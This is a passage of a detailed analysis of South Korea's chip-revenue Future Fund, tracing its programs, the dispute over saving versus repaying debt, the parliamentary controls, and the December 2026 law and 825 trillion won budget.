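| Child allowance | 2,482 | 2,927 |
| Youth savings | 745 | 1,701 |
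| Rural basic income | 234 | 1,166 |
| Birth grants | | 698 |
| Rent support for young people | 130 | 232 |
| Marriage payment | | 166 |
| Investment fund for children | | 147 |

The government would raise the child allowance to 200,000 won a month, or up to 300,000 in some regions, and gradually extend it to children up to age 12. Officials were also developing an index for giving places more support the farther they are from Seoul and the faster they are losing people. They planned to use it from the 2027 budget onward, according to KDI.

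The youth savings program adds government money to what young people save. The government proposed dropping the program's limits on personal and household income and raising the higher of its contribution rates from 12 to 15 percent of savings. A new rate of 25 percent would apply to young people who take jobs at small and medium-sized companies outside the capital area.

The youth account also included 1.4 trillion won for public rental housing and 400 billion won for help finding a first job, two new programs that are not in the table.

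Couples who register their marriage from 1 January 2027 would receive 1 million won, or 500,000 won each, whatever their age or income. The payment would replace a tax credit of the same size. 김 (2026) explained in *결혼하면 100만원·둘째 낳으면 1200만원···2027년 달라지는 정부 지원* that people who owed little or no tax could not use the credit in full. Each person could receive the payment only once. Remarriages would qualify, and local governments would share the cost, according to 소 (2026) in *2027년부터 결혼만 하면 100만원 준다?*.

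The birth grants would start with children born in July 2027 and combine two existing benefits, a voucher for newborns and a monthly payment to parents. Parents would receive 10 million won for a first child, 12 million for a second and 15 million for each further child, in four payments over a year. Each amount would be 5 million won higher in regions that qualify for extra support. The grants would also replace tax credits of 300,000 to 700,000 won.

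The 2027 budget for these grants covers only half a year of births, and some payments for those children fall in 2028. A full year should therefore cost more than twice as much. The child allowance will also cost more as the age limit rises.

### Cash support compared with AI

임 and 이 counted 5.41 trillion won for four programs to strengthen the country's AI industry, 1.63 trillion less than for the seven support programs. They argued that this did not fit the fund's purpose. Kim Jung-sik, an economist at Yonsei University, told them that cash payments leave less money for new industries and technologies. Kim Woo-cheol, a tax specialist at the University of Seoul, said that a rural basic income was an ordinary income subsidy that did little to prepare for the future. He would rather have spent the savings money on training young people for work in the AI era.

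The comparison depends heavily on which programs count as cash. The youth savings program costs 1.70 trillion won, slightly more than the gap. If it counts as investment, because people have to save to benefit, the fund spends a little more on AI than on cash. Counting scholarships and pay for work placements as cash would widen the gap by several hundred billion won. About 33 trillion won of the program spending belongs to neither group.

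The fund is also only one source of money for AI. The whole budget includes 21.3 trillion won for the megaprojects, three times the cost of the seven support programs. The analysis is therefore better evidence of the fund's purpose than of the government's overall priorities.

More than half of the 7.04 trillion won was already in the budget before the fund existed. The government spent 3.59 trillion won on four of the seven programs in 2026. Using the fund for them would free money in the general account for other spending, but it would also make benefits that families already receive depend on revenue from the chip boom.

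### Young people as an investment

The government treated spending on young people as a form of investment. On 28 August the budget ministry presented 43.3 trillion won of support for them across the whole 2027 budget, 53.5 percent more than in 2026. It described them as a key investment priority, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils 2027 budget plan to support youths at different life stages* (2026). In the ministry's example, a person could receive up to 195.82 million won by the age of 34 through birth grants, childcare, and support for education, housing, savings and work.

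The government argued for steady investment over several years in young people as well as industry. It also wanted the gains from chips to reach people and places that had not benefited from the boom.

South Korea's falling birth rate strengthens the case for investing in the young. The country has a third fewer children than in 2010, so its future economy will depend more on the skills and health of each child. The case is strongest for programs such as work placements, which give students experience they can soon use in a job. It is much weaker for the marriage payment, because one million won is small compared with the cost of setting up a home, and most payments will go to couples who would have married anyway.

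### Permanent benefits and temporary revenue

A child allowance can be a good investment, but it is a poor fit for the Future Fund. On 26 August, an official in the president's office said the fund was not permanent and would suit programs that could show results within three or four years, the news site inews24 reported. A child born in 2027 will not start work until the late 2040s, so any gain in tax revenue from the allowance is decades away.

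Benefits like this are also hard to withdraw. If chip profits fall, the government can delay its next purchase of GPUs, but families will have planned around a monthly payment. The 96.9 trillion won in the reserve could pay for the seven programs for almost 14 years at their 2027 cost. But in a downturn the reserve would also have to support the fund's other programs, and it could cover all of them together for only about two years.

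The Naratsallim Research Institute, a private group that studies public finance, concluded that about half of the youth account, 6.6 trillion won, was for programs that did not belong there. Some of the programs, including the child allowance, also benefited people in their 40s or older, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo. The institute wanted ministries to pay for such programs, and for any that would continue indefinitely, from the general account or existing funds.

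By November, as the National Assembly examined the budget, proposals to use the fund for school facilities and fire services had joined those for the child allowance and birth grants. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun warned that the fund could become a way to satisfy special requests, some of which overlapped with the work of existing funds.

Members of the ruling Democratic Party raised the same problem in a budget subcommittee on 26 November. Lee Yeon-hee said the child allowance would run for 50 years or more once it started, while the fund was temporary. Park Jie-won said members of another committee wanted the welfare ministry to run the program directly. If the allowance were in the fund, the finance committee would examine its budget, although the welfare committee knows the subject better. Lee Kwang-jae, who chaired the budget committee, said most members thought the program should move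 to another account because the law would require the spending every year.

Jeon Jin-sook, also of the Democratic Party, objected that the welfare ministry's first plan covered only children born from July 2027. Vice Welfare Minister Hyun Soo-yeop answered that changing the payment system would take time and that including children born from January would cost more.

Vice Budget Minister Jo Yong-beom told the subcommittee that the government was working on how to pay for the allowance and consulting the relevant ministries and committees. He did not name a lasting source of money. A week later, the final budget moved 11 programs out of the fund, including the child allowance and the marriage and birth payments, according to 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026).

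## September to November 2026: saving, debt repayment and parliamentary control

The 2027 budget proposal put 104.4 trillion won into the Future Fund's reserve, including the 7.5 trillion in the program accounts, while the general account would borrow 100.1 trillion won. In September, the newspaper Segye Ilbo found broad agreement that such a sudden rise in revenue should be set aside in some form. But the People Power Party and many economists wanted the government to borrow less first.

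### Borrowing 100 trillion won while saving 104 trillion

The general account borrows from the Public Capital Management Fund (공공자금관리기금), which raises the money by selling government bonds. Under the proposal, the Future Fund would deposit only 1 trillion won of its reserve there and place the other 103.4 trillion with non-bank financial institutions. The government would therefore sell bonds to investors while giving financial firms a similar sum to manage. The National Assembly Budget Office warned that this was inefficient, according to *미래기금 103조 쌓고 국채로 100조 빌린다…예정처 "재정운용 비효율"* (여, 2026).

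The state loses money by holding the reserve if it pays more interest on its bonds than the reserve earns. The average interest rate on its bonds rose from 2.66 percent in 2025 to 3.76 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and reached 4.25 percent in September. The government's minimum target return for the reserve was the yield on three-year government bonds, about 3.8 percent. If the whole reserve earned only that minimum while the state borrowed at September's rate, the state would lose about 470 billion won a year.

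On 26 November, 52 current and former heads and members of ten economics and public finance societies asked the government to reconsider the fund and the budget. Segye Ilbo noted that such scholars had last issued a joint statement on public finances in 2003, when they called for pension reform. The group estimated a loss of more than 200 billion won a year, based on October's bond rate of 4.07 percent and a return of 3.85 percent, the government's own example. They argued that the government should first cut spending until it had a surplus, and then save only from that surplus. They also proposed a public debate with the budget ministry and the Budget Office before the vote.

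Kim Woo-cheol, a tax specialist at the University of Seoul, heads the Korean Association of Public Finance, one of the ten societies. He said the government was borrowing 100 trillion won to build a 100 trillion won reservoir. Ryu Deok-hyun, the president's fiscal adviser, replied the same day that the reserve was "not money that disappears" but a financial asset of the state, as 여 (2026) reported in *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제*. Ryu asked whether an analysis that counted debts but ignored assets could be complete.

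Ryu's argument is stronger as long as the money stays in the reserve. A state that borrows 100 and holds 100 is no poorer, apart from the difference in interest. One official budget measure combines the government's accounts and funds, excluding social security, so the fund's saving offsets most of the general account's borrowing. On that measure, the 2027 deficit is less than 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) but grows again from 2028, according to *‘관리재정수지’ 적자 줄었지만… 2028년부터 다시 악화* (이, 2026). Once the government spends the reserve on programs, however, it still owes the debt but no longer has the savings to offset it.

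### The opposition's case for repaying debt

President Lee told the National Assembly on 2 November that government debt would fall from 51.6 percent of GDP in 2026 to 48.3 percent in 2027. Jeong Jeom-sik, the People Power Party's floor leader, called this an illusion that afternoon. He said that the chip boom had made the economy larger, but that the debt itself would grow from 1,412.8 trillion won to 1,519.8 trillion and, under the government's own plan, reach 1,734.1 trillion in 2030. He demanded that the government use the reserve to reduce debt (김, 2026, *미래대응기금 104조, 2028 총선용 여유자금이냐*).

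Jeong's point about the ratio is sound. The two percentages imply that GDP in 2027 will be 15 percent larger, before adjusting for inflation, than the 2026 figure behind the first ratio. Part of that increase is probably a correction to an older forecast. With 5 percent growth, the same debt would be about 53 percent of GDP, and the ratio would have risen. If chip prices drive much of the growth, a fall in those prices could push the ratio up again without any new borrowing.

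The full reserve would have kept debt in 2027 almost unchanged from 2026, at about 1,415 trillion won, or 45 percent of GDP. The final budget made a much smaller change and put the debt at 1,509.5 trillion won, or 48.0 percent of GDP, according to 박 (2026), in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*.

Jeong also asked whether the government was keeping the money to hand out before the 2028 general election. He offered no evidence, but the bill's loose conditions for using the reserve made the suspicion hard to dispel.

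Lee answered that the reserve would let the government maintain spending in a downturn without issuing more bonds. He added that the government had cut 107.2 trillion won from 6,476 programs and ended about 2,100 of them. Total spending in the proposal still rose by 12.8 percent, so the cuts made room for other programs and did not reduce borrowing.

Some finance ministry officials agreed with the opposition on debt. The anonymous post of 28 August on the ministry's message board argued that a government should repay debt in good years and, if it later needs money, pass a supplementary budget and issue bonds again. A ministry official who used to work on the budget told the business daily Hankyung much the same. Lee had said in June that using the revenue to repay national debt would be foolish.

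### What a won can do

The budget assumes an interest rate of 4.1 percent on new bonds. At that rate, the 100.1 trillion won that the general account borrows will cost about 4.1 trillion won a year. For each 100 won of chip revenue, the government's choices compare as follows:

| Use of 100 won | Result each year | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Issue fewer bonds | Saves 4.1 won in interest | Interest rates are high and likely to fall |
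| Hold in reserve | Earns about 3.8 won | Borrowing may be slow or expensive in a downturn |
| Invest in a program | Depends on the program | The program adds more than 4.1 won to national income |

A program needs a higher return if it has to pay for itself through tax revenue. National taxes in 2027 should be about 19 percent of GDP, so a program would have to add around 22 won to national income every year to bring in 4.1 won of tax. A good research project or power line might do that. Most of the fund's programs will not, but the government can still justify a program if its benefits to the country exceed the interest.

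Whether to save or borrow less depends mainly on future interest rates. Suppose the government will need 100 won in two years. It can sell a ten-year bond now at 4.07 percent and hold the money in reserve at 3.85 percent until then, or it can wait and sell an eight-year bond when it needs the money. Ignoring compound interest, the results are:

| Bond rate in two years | Cheaper choice | Saving by the end of the ten years |
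|---|---|---|
| 2.66 percent, the 2025 average | Borrow later | 11.7 won |
| 3.5 percent | Borrow later | 5.0 won |
| 4.13 percent | No difference | 0 |
| 5.0 percent | Hold a reserve | 7.0 won |

Central banks usually cut interest rates in a recession, so the government could probably borrow more cheaply in a bust than in late 2026, unless investors lost confidence in South Korea because of its dependence on chips. A reserve would insure against that risk, and a loss of 200 to 500 billion won a year is small for a government that spends 825 trillion. But the government had not shown why it needed a reserve as large as 104 trillion won.

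The Budget Office proposed that the budget and finance ministries calculate how much readily available money the government would need to stabilize the budget, and use the rest to issue fewer bonds. In its example, using 30 trillion won this way would save about 1.23 trillion won in interest a year. Kim Hak-su, a senior fellow at KDI, similarly wanted the government to show that a separate fund was worth more than lower debt. He also called for the law to set clear rules on saving, investing and withdrawing the money.

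The government could move the 30 trillion won in two ways. A transfer to the general account would reduce the deficit, but the Future Fund could not get the money back. A deposit in the Public Capital Management Fund would also replace bond issuance, and the Future Fund would keep a claim on the money. However, if the Future Fund withdrew the deposit in a downturn, the Public Capital Management Fund would probably have to sell bonds to repay it. For the state as a whole, the deposit is close to borrowing less now and more later.

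The reserve has one practical advantage over debt repayment, which is speed. A government that has repaid debt must ask the National Assembly for a supplementary budget before it can borrow again. The fund's critics saw that vote as a reason to prefer repayment.

A reserve also has to hold its value when the government needs it. The bill allows the fund to invest in shares and bonds as well as deposits. *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은* (김, 2026) pointed out that the government could lose money if it had to sell such assets in a hurry. Korean shares would be an especially poor choice, because Samsung and SK hynix make up a large part of the market, and their share prices and tax payments would probably fall in the same downturn.

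### The forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The Budget Office forecasts 167.8 trillion won of above-trend revenue for 2027, more than the government does. 임 reported that the Office expects such revenue again in 2028, but none in 2029 or 2030. In July, before it defined the term, the government expected additional revenue until 2030.

The office based its estimate on the government's medium-term fiscal plan and its own forecasts. Above-trend revenue ends as soon as the rising benchmark catches up with domestic taxes, so the office could make its estimate without predicting that the chip taxes would disappear. The fund's other sources are too irregular to pay for programs that run every year.

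Many of the programs do run every year. The Budget Office judged that 21.2 trillion of the 45.4 trillion won in proposed program spending was likely to recur, or 46.7 percent. Staff of the National Assembly's finance committee sorted the fund's 129 programs by origin:

| Origin | Share of program spending (percent) |
|---|---|
| Existing programs, moved unchanged | 40.1 |
| Existing programs, moved and reorganized | 17.2 |
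| New programs | 42.7 |

The unchanged programs cost 18.2 trillion won and included items only loosely connected to the accounts that funded them. For instance, the growth engines account would spend 350 billion won on electricity discounts for low-income households and other groups. KEPCO had paid for part of these discounts with its own money.

The ministry expected larger and additional programs to require more money in later years but said it could not yet reasonably predict how much, according to 이 (2026), in *미래기금 지방 보조사업비 3년간 쓴다…회계연도 예외 더 길게*. Without a projection, the National Assembly could not judge whether the reserve was large enough.

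### How long the reserve would last

The final budget gives the fund a reserve of 129.2 trillion won and 39 trillion won of program spending. If no new money came in, the reserve would last about this long:

| What the reserve pays for | Duration |
|---|---|
| Programs at their 2027 cost | 3.3 years |
| Programs that grow by 5 percent a year | 3.1 years |
| Programs at their 2027 cost, plus gaps in the budget like the shortfalls of 2023 and 2024 | 1.5 years |

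Investment returns would add a few months to the first two estimates. If above-trend revenue covers the programs in 2028 and then stops, the reserve could pay for them until early 2032. If the government also had to fill large budget gaps from 2029, the reserve would run out by mid-2030.

Kim compared the proposed reserve of 104.4 trillion won with the combined shortfalls of 87.2 trillion won in 2023 and 2024. The reserve was 1.2 times as large, but the comparison leaves out the programs, which would need money in the same years.

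However, a fall in chip taxes alone may leave a smaller gap than those shortfalls suggest. If the two chipmakers' corporate tax fell from 125 trillion won to their old record of 15.6 trillion and other taxes stayed the same, domestic taxes would drop from about 530 trillion won to 420 trillion. A benchmark that starts at the estimated 372 trillion in 2027 and grows by 6.1 percent a year would reach 420 trillion only in 2029. Until then, the general account would have its full benchmark revenue without help from the fund.

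In practice, other taxes would fall too. If the benchmark were reset every year, the government could claim a much larger gap and use up the reserve sooner.

Kim Woo-cheol told Segye Ilbo that the fund could be empty by 2029 if chip prices began to fall in the third quarter of 2027. He wanted the government to cut spending and use at least 30 trillion won a year to repay debt.

The timing of corporate tax makes his scenario more dangerous than it looks. Because the chipmakers pay late, a fall in prices after June 2027 would hardly affect the fund's first year. The money would arrive as planned, and ministries would start their programs. The loss would show up in the final returns of March 2028, after that year's budget had become law.

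Kim's scenario is a test and does not predict when the boom will end. Earlier chip booms were short, and the last one ended in the losses of 2023. Demand for AI could last longer, because companies that build data centers plan several years ahead. The first phase of the data center megaproject, for example, runs to 2029.

But profits can fall while demand is still growing. Under the megaprojects, South Korea is to double its memory production capacity within five years, and foreign competitors can expand too. If the new factories produce more than customers need, prices will drop even in a year of record sales. Chipmakers could also lose orders if lenders become more cautious, because companies that borrow to build data centers may delay them even if many people use their AI.

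The International Monetary Fund (IMF) approved of the fund as a buffer against falling revenue but warned against using volatile income for permanent or fixed spending. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 October, Jeong Tae-ho of the Democratic Party cited only the favorable part. He said the head of the IMF considered the fund a very suitable tool for combining fiscal and monetary policy, Segye Ilbo reported. He also blamed the rise in debt on the previous government, saying its tight budgets had hurt the economy. The opposition and some experts at the hearing wanted to scrap the fund.

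### The power to change 30 percent of an item

The government's amendment to the National Finance Act would have allowed it to change the amount for each of the Future Fund's major spending items by up to 30 percent without a new vote. In December the National Assembly reduced the limit to 20 percent, the usual limit for funds that run programs.

These items often exceed a trillion won. For an item of 2 trillion won, the ministry could have added or removed 600 billion instead of 400 billion. If it had raised every item by the maximum, program spending would have grown by 13.6 trillion won under the higher limit and 9.1 trillion under the usual one. The fund could have covered either increase from its reserve of more than 100 trillion won. The amounts would also have grown with the fund as excess revenue from 2026 came in.

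On 25 August, before the government submitted its bill, 김 and 송 (2026) reported in *박홍근 "100조 이상 미래대응기금, 세수 변동성 완화장치로"* that critics said the fund would be partly outside the National Assembly's control. The anonymous finance ministry official went further and said this was the fund's purpose. Another official in that ministry told Hankyung that the fund's purposes were so broad that the budget ministry would get a "second general account." Both officials worked for a rival ministry that had lost the contest over the chip revenue, but the text of the amendment supported their concern.

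On 12 November, the Korea Herald editorial *Future fund's misuse* (2026) called the fund a potential "piggy bank" for the Lee administration. It questioned why this fund should have a higher limit than others and described the 30 percent power as "arrogant." It also listed spending that it considered far from the fund's mission, including 5.67 billion won for the residences of ministers and vice ministers and 100 billion won for special allowances at public institutions. The spending on residences is embarrassing but makes up only about 0.01 percent of program spending. The editorial's stronger evidence was the Budget Office's finding that nearly half of the program money would go to recurring programs.

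The government argued that the National Assembly votes on the fund's plan every year and that any later change must stay within the limits and procedures set by law. This answers the charge that the fund would have no parliamentary control, but it does not explain why the fund needed more freedom than other funds. Ministries may have to react to price changes when buying GPUs, but they can usually wait for a vote before changing spending on scholarships or community centers.

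The percentage limit also does not restrict what the money is spent on. A government could stay within the limit and still move money from AI research to a popular regional program just before an election. In September, experts proposed that major changes to the fund's purpose should require the National Assembly's approval, regardless of the amount. That would protect the fund's purpose better than lowering the limit, but the law would have to define a major change.

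### Three years to spend regional subsidies

Under Korean budget law, each year's income should pay for that year's spending. A fund normally cannot carry money for a program into the next year. It can do so only if it has already committed the money, for example by signing a contract, but could not pay it out for an unavoidable reason.

The government wanted looser rules for subsidies to local governments from the Future Fund's regions account:

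| | Ordinary funds | Regions account, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Last year to spend money from the 2027 plan | 2028 | 2029 |
| Unavoidable reason for the delay | Required | Required |
| Contract or other commitment in the first year | Required | Not required |
| Report to the finance and budget ministers and the state auditor | Required | Required |

A budget ministry official said that design work or residents' objections to a site can delay construction in the first or second year. The local government would then have to return the subsidy and apply again. The ministry borrowed the carry-over rule from the special account for balanced regional development, which also lets local governments carry money over for up to two years.

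This is a better argument than the one for the 30 percent power because it is based on a real problem and has a precedent. A town cannot plan, design and build a public center in 12 months. But the proposal also removed the contract requirement, so a local government could hold the money until 2029 before signing one. Requiring a contract by the end of the second year would have allowed for most delays and still put pressure on slow projects.

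The editorial objected more strongly to a provision that let local governments keep unused money from the Future Fund and spend it on similar projects. Normally they have to return what is left of a central government subsidy when a project ends. The provision rewards local governments for building cheaply, but it also encourages them to ask for more than they need. The National Assembly would not have voted on the projects that the leftover money paid for.

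The multipurpose centers show how much money the looser rules could cover. According to the editorial, the government planned to choose 90 local governments in an open competition. Sixty would receive 20 billion won each for new centers and 30 would receive 10 billion won each for renovations, a total that matches the 1.5 trillion won in the regions account. If a quarter of the projects ran a year late, several hundred billion won could still be unspent in 2029.

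By late November the parties had settled none of this. On 27 November a budget subcommittee postponed its decision on all the fund's programs, five days before the legal deadline for the budget. The fund's bill could still move forward because it had been designated as a bill attached to the budget, so it would go to the full National Assembly automatically on 1 December.

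## December 2026: the law, the final budget and a new cash proposal

The two main parties settled their dispute over the Future Fund on the morning of 2 December, hours before the legal deadline for the budget. Han Byung-do, the Democratic Party's floor leader, and Jeong Jeom-sik of the People Power Party had negotiated through the previous day without reaching a deal. The vice budget minister joined them that afternoon, inews24 reported. Under the deal, the fund would go ahead with tighter rules, and the government would spend 825 trillion won in 2027, 4.1 trillion more than it had proposed.

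The National Assembly voted on both that night:

| Vote | Present | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund law | 262 | 158 | 95 | 9 |
| 2027 budget | 251 | 181 | 34 | 36 |

*미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (이데일리, 2026) reports the result for the law, and *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) reports the result for the budget. The People Power Party is the only opposition party with anywhere near 95 seats, so most of its members must have voted against the law, even though their leaders had agreed to let it through. They were much less hostile to the budget, although it included the fund's spending plan.

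### What each side gained

The Democratic Party got the fund, with all four program accounts. The People Power Party won some concession on each of its three objections: that the government would have too much discretion, that local governments would lose money and that repaying debt should come first.

The government can change each major spending item by up to 20 percent without a new vote, instead of the 30 percent it wanted. Because the National Assembly also cut program spending, the most the government can add or remove in total fell from 13.6 trillion won to 7.8 trillion.

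A new clause in the law lets the government repay bonds from the reserve. The 20 percent limit does not apply to these repayments, according to 박, so the government could use much more of the reserve for them. But the clause does not require it to repay anything, and President Lee had opposed making debt repayment a priority.

Jeong's party had asked for 50 trillion won of debt repayment and got 5 trillion. He called this unsatisfying but a small reward for holding out (이, 2026, *초과 세수 10.8조 ‘지방 재정’ 지원… 여야 825조 예산안 합의*). The 5 trillion comes on top of 12.5 trillion in the September plan, so the government will reduce its net bond issuance in 2027 by 17.5 trillion won. At an interest rate of 4.1 percent, the additional 5 trillion saves about 200 billion won a year.

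Jeong also took credit for protecting the local government grant, which he said the government had tried to put into the fund. Under the deal, local governments receive 10.8 trillion won of the excess revenue from 2026, the share they were already due under the old formula. The opposition therefore preserved that share for one year, but local governments will almost certainly still lose about 30 trillion won in 2027 under the new formula.

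The Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller progressive party, objected to how the two big parties had reached the deal. Its floor leader, Kim Joon-hyung, said that committee work on the fund's bill had practically stopped. A small group that keeps no transcript had then taken over the programs the budget subcommittee had left undecided, and the two floor leaders had settled the rest in private. This is an awkward start for the fund, because the government had answered worries about parliamentary control by pointing to the yearly vote on the fund's plan, and the public cannot check how lawmakers arrived at the first vote.

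Reports of the deal mention no other changes to the fund's rules. If there were none, the law still sets no fixed condition for using the reserve to fill a budget gap, and local governments can still spend their 2027 subsidies as late as 2029.

### How the fund grew to 201.5 trillion won

The fund's programs shrank in the National Assembly, but the fund itself grew by almost a quarter. The increase comes from the excess revenue of 2026, which was not part of the September proposal:

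| Step | Amount (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Excess revenue from domestic taxes in 2026 | 56.2 |
| Local government grant | −10.8 |
| Lower bond issuance | −5.0 |
| Most that the fund could receive | 40.4 |
| Further deductions | −1.2 |
| Expected payment into the fund | 39.2 |
| Fund in the September proposal | 162.3 |
| Final fund | 201.5 |

The reductions that lead to the 40.4 trillion won figure come from 임. After the vote, a budget ministry official put the expected payment at 39.2 trillion won, The Korea Herald reported. The difference of 1.2 trillion won is probably the deduction for shortfalls in other accounts and funds.

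The 39.2 trillion won is still an estimate, because the government will not know its full 2026 revenue until the year is over. It also has to complete the transfer procedures. If revenue in the last weeks of the year is lower than expected, the fund will probably start with a smaller reserve, since the National Assembly has already set the program budgets.

This division of the excess revenue includes nothing for the cost of past financial rescues, although the legal sequence would require at least 13.6 trillion won for it. According to 김, the government said in September that the 2027 budget would finish repaying the public money spent on rescues after the financial crisis of the late 1990s. That may be why the government could offer the Future Fund almost everything that remained.

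The final budget divides program spending among the four accounts as follows:

| Program account | Amount (trillion won) | Share of program spending (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth engines | 13.71 | 35 |
| Regions | 9.85 | 25 |
| Education and talent | 9.03 | 23 |
| Youth | 6.38 | 16 |
| Total | 38.97 | |

The growth engines account is now the largest, overtaking the regions account, which was the largest in September. The youth account fell from 13.3 trillion won to less than half that. The September figure included some reserves, so the cut to actual youth programs was smaller, but this account lost the most when the National Assembly moved programs out of the fund.

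### Where the other 33 trillion won goes

Programs and the reserve account for only 168.2 trillion of the fund's 201.5 trillion won:

| Use of the fund | September proposal (trillion won) | Final budget (trillion won) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 45.4 | 39.0 | −6.4 |
| Reserve | 104.4 | 129.2 | +24.8 |
| Everything else | 12.5 | 33.3 | +20.8 |
| Total | 162.3 | 201.5 | +39.2 |

In September, "everything else" was simply the money for issuing fewer bonds. In December, news reports described four more uses of the fund's money. Together with the original item, they come very close to the new amount:

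| Use | Amount (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Lower bond issuance, planned in September | 12.5 |
| Lower bond issuance, added in December | 5.0 |
| Programs moved to other budgets | 6.9 |
| Increase in total spending | 4.1 |
| Support for the Housing and Urban Fund | 5.0 |
| Total | 33.5 |

This breakdown is an estimate that combines figures from several reports. Rounding could explain the difference of 0.2 trillion won.

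The least certain item is the 5 trillion won that the parties added in December to reduce bond issuance. 이 reported that it would come from the Future Fund, but 임 listed 5 trillion won for the same purpose among the deductions made from excess revenue before the money reaches the fund. If both reports describe the same 5 trillion won, it does not belong in the table, and about 5 trillion won of the fund has no known use.

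The debt figures suggest that there were two separate reductions, one in 2026 and one in 2027. Projected government debt at the end of 2027 is 10.3 trillion won lower in the final budget than in the proposal, and a single reduction of 5 trillion won would explain only about half of that difference.

The two housing items could also overlap. The Housing and Urban Fund, which finances public housing and home loans, is taking over the youth rental housing program from the Future Fund. Some of the 5 trillion won for the housing fund may be meant for this program, in which case that money appears in the table twice.

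### New spending and new labels

The government doesn't count transfers between its own accounts and funds in total spending, so it can move trillions of won out of the Future Fund this way without changing the total.

The transfer of the 11 programs mostly changes which account or fund pays for them. The general account takes over the child allowance and the marriage and birth payments, and the housing fund takes over youth rental housing. The plan to move public institutions out of the capital area also left the Future Fund. The 6.9 trillion won for these programs moved with them. The National Assembly made cuts totaling 6.2 trillion won across the whole budget, less than the amount transferred, so it cannot have counted the full transfer as a cut.

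The label still matters after 2027. As members of the Democratic Party had wanted in November, the child allowance no longer depends directly on chip revenue. But the money that moved with the programs covers only 2027. From 2028 the government has to fund them from the general account every year, and the fund's rule limits how much of a boom's tax revenue goes into that account.

The transfer also makes the fund look more like an investment fund, although families will receive as much government money as before. The child allowance and the marriage and birth payments were to cost 3.8 trillion won in 2027, more than half of the amount that moved. They were three of the seven cash and direct support programs that 임 and 이 counted in September, which together made up 15.5 percent of program spending. If the other four stayed in the fund with the same budgets, that share is now about 8 percent.

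The National Assembly Budget Office had classed 21.2 trillion won of the proposed programs as likely to recur. Even if all 6.9 trillion won that moved came from these programs, 14.3 trillion won of spending likely to recur would remain, or 37 percent of program spending.

The National Assembly also added five programs to the fund, including 1 trillion won to repair old school buildings. This returns a small part of the roughly 31 trillion won that schools lose in 2027 under the new grant formula.

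Unlike the transfers, the 4.1 trillion won increase raises total spending, which will grow by 13.3 percent from the original 2026 budget instead of the proposed 12.8 percent. The increase is the net result of 6.2 trillion won in cuts and 10.3 trillion in additions. Jobs, consumer finance and housing receive a combined 2.9 trillion won, according to *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living* (Oh, 2026), an article on the government's website. Other additions go to daycare fees for children under three, meals at daycare centers, scholarships at private regional universities and allowances for veterans. Korea Pro's *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) noted that the support for households could soften the effect of higher interest rates.

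The parties stressed that the increase would not require new bonds, because the fund would pay for it. But spending 4.1 trillion won of savings makes the state poorer by the same amount as borrowing it would, apart from a small difference in interest. Some of the additions, such as the daycare fees, will also need money every year. The government had presented the reserve as protection against a fall in revenue, but the National Assembly drew on it for everyday spending before the fund had started.

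Transferring 5 trillion won to the Housing and Urban Fund does not in itself add to total spending. If the housing fund uses the money to build or lend more, the government will do more for housing than it had planned. If the money replaces borrowing or withdrawals from the housing fund's own savings, little will change except where the government keeps its money.

### The experts' verdicts

Economists whom Park interviewed after the vote disagreed about the result. Hwang Sung-hyun, an economist at Incheon National University, said that a government with such good tax revenue could save a little on spending and use the money to repay debt or build a reserve. His basic objection to the fund was that the government was adding to its debt while building up large savings.

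The final budget strengthens his argument. In the proposed budget, the reserve was only slightly larger than the general account's borrowing. If the December deal lowers that borrowing to about 95 trillion won, the government could use the reserve instead of borrowing and still have about 34 trillion won left.

The tax specialist Kim Woo-cheol criticized the new clause on repaying bonds. He said it makes sense for a government to save a surplus and repay debt with it later, but a government that borrows to create a fund and then repays bonds from it is only paying off debt with borrowed money. He is right about 2027, when selling fewer bonds would be simpler than selling them and repaying others. But if the reserve later turns out to be too large, the clause lets the government use it to reduce debt without waiting for a supplementary budget.

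Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, questioned whether 20 percent was a small amount. He thought the fund would still be borrowing to invest in shares. In his view, the state should use the chip windfall to repay debt and prepare for future pension costs. The fund's risk from shares will depend on its investment policy, and the government's target return is low enough that the fund does not need to hold many shares.

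Critics also said the transfer of 11 programs showed that the government had thought little about whether they needed the fund. That is hard to dispute, since the National Assembly moved the programs, rather than ending them, within three months of receiving the budget.

Others considered the budget a reasonable compromise. They thought the government had secured money to restructure the economy and could still adapt its use to later conditions, while the National Assembly had gained more control. The figures support the point about control, because both the program budget and the government's freedom to change it are smaller than in September, but the deal changed borrowing much less.

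### The K-Bonus

Kim Min-seok, the leader of the Democratic Party, praised the budget for combining future growth, help for households and sound public finances. He also wrote on social media that the government should consider using excess revenue for a national dividend, or "K-Bonus," according to *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026). Like the dividend that Kim Yong-beom proposed in May, the K-Bonus would come from taxes the government already collects.

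Kim Min-seok cited the central bank's estimates of the additional value from the chip boom and said the challenge was to make this wealth circulate. Companies should reinvest their share, and the government should spend its share on household support and investment. Recent figures suggest that the boom was doing little for many households:

| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Household income, third quarter | 0.8 percent higher than a year earlier |
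| Household income after inflation, third quarter | 2.1 percent lower than a year earlier |
| Retail sales, October | 4.2 percent lower than in September, the steepest fall since July 2020 |
| Number of people in work, October | 139,000 more than a year earlier, compared with an average increase of 193,000 in 2025 |
| Number of young people in work | Down for 49 months in a row |

The income figures are the best evidence for his case, because they cover a whole quarter and show that prices rose faster than earnings. The retail figure covers one month and could partly reverse. The fall in youth employment began long before the chip boom, and a single payment would do little about it.

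On 3 December, the party's policy chief, Kwon Chil-seung, said Kim was worried that the benefits of the boom were not trickling down. Two large companies accounted for much of the growth in tax revenue, and Kwon wanted the government to examine why so little of that money reached ordinary people. He suggested that a supplementary budget could pay for the dividend, and noted that the government had discretion over about 20 percent of the Future Fund.

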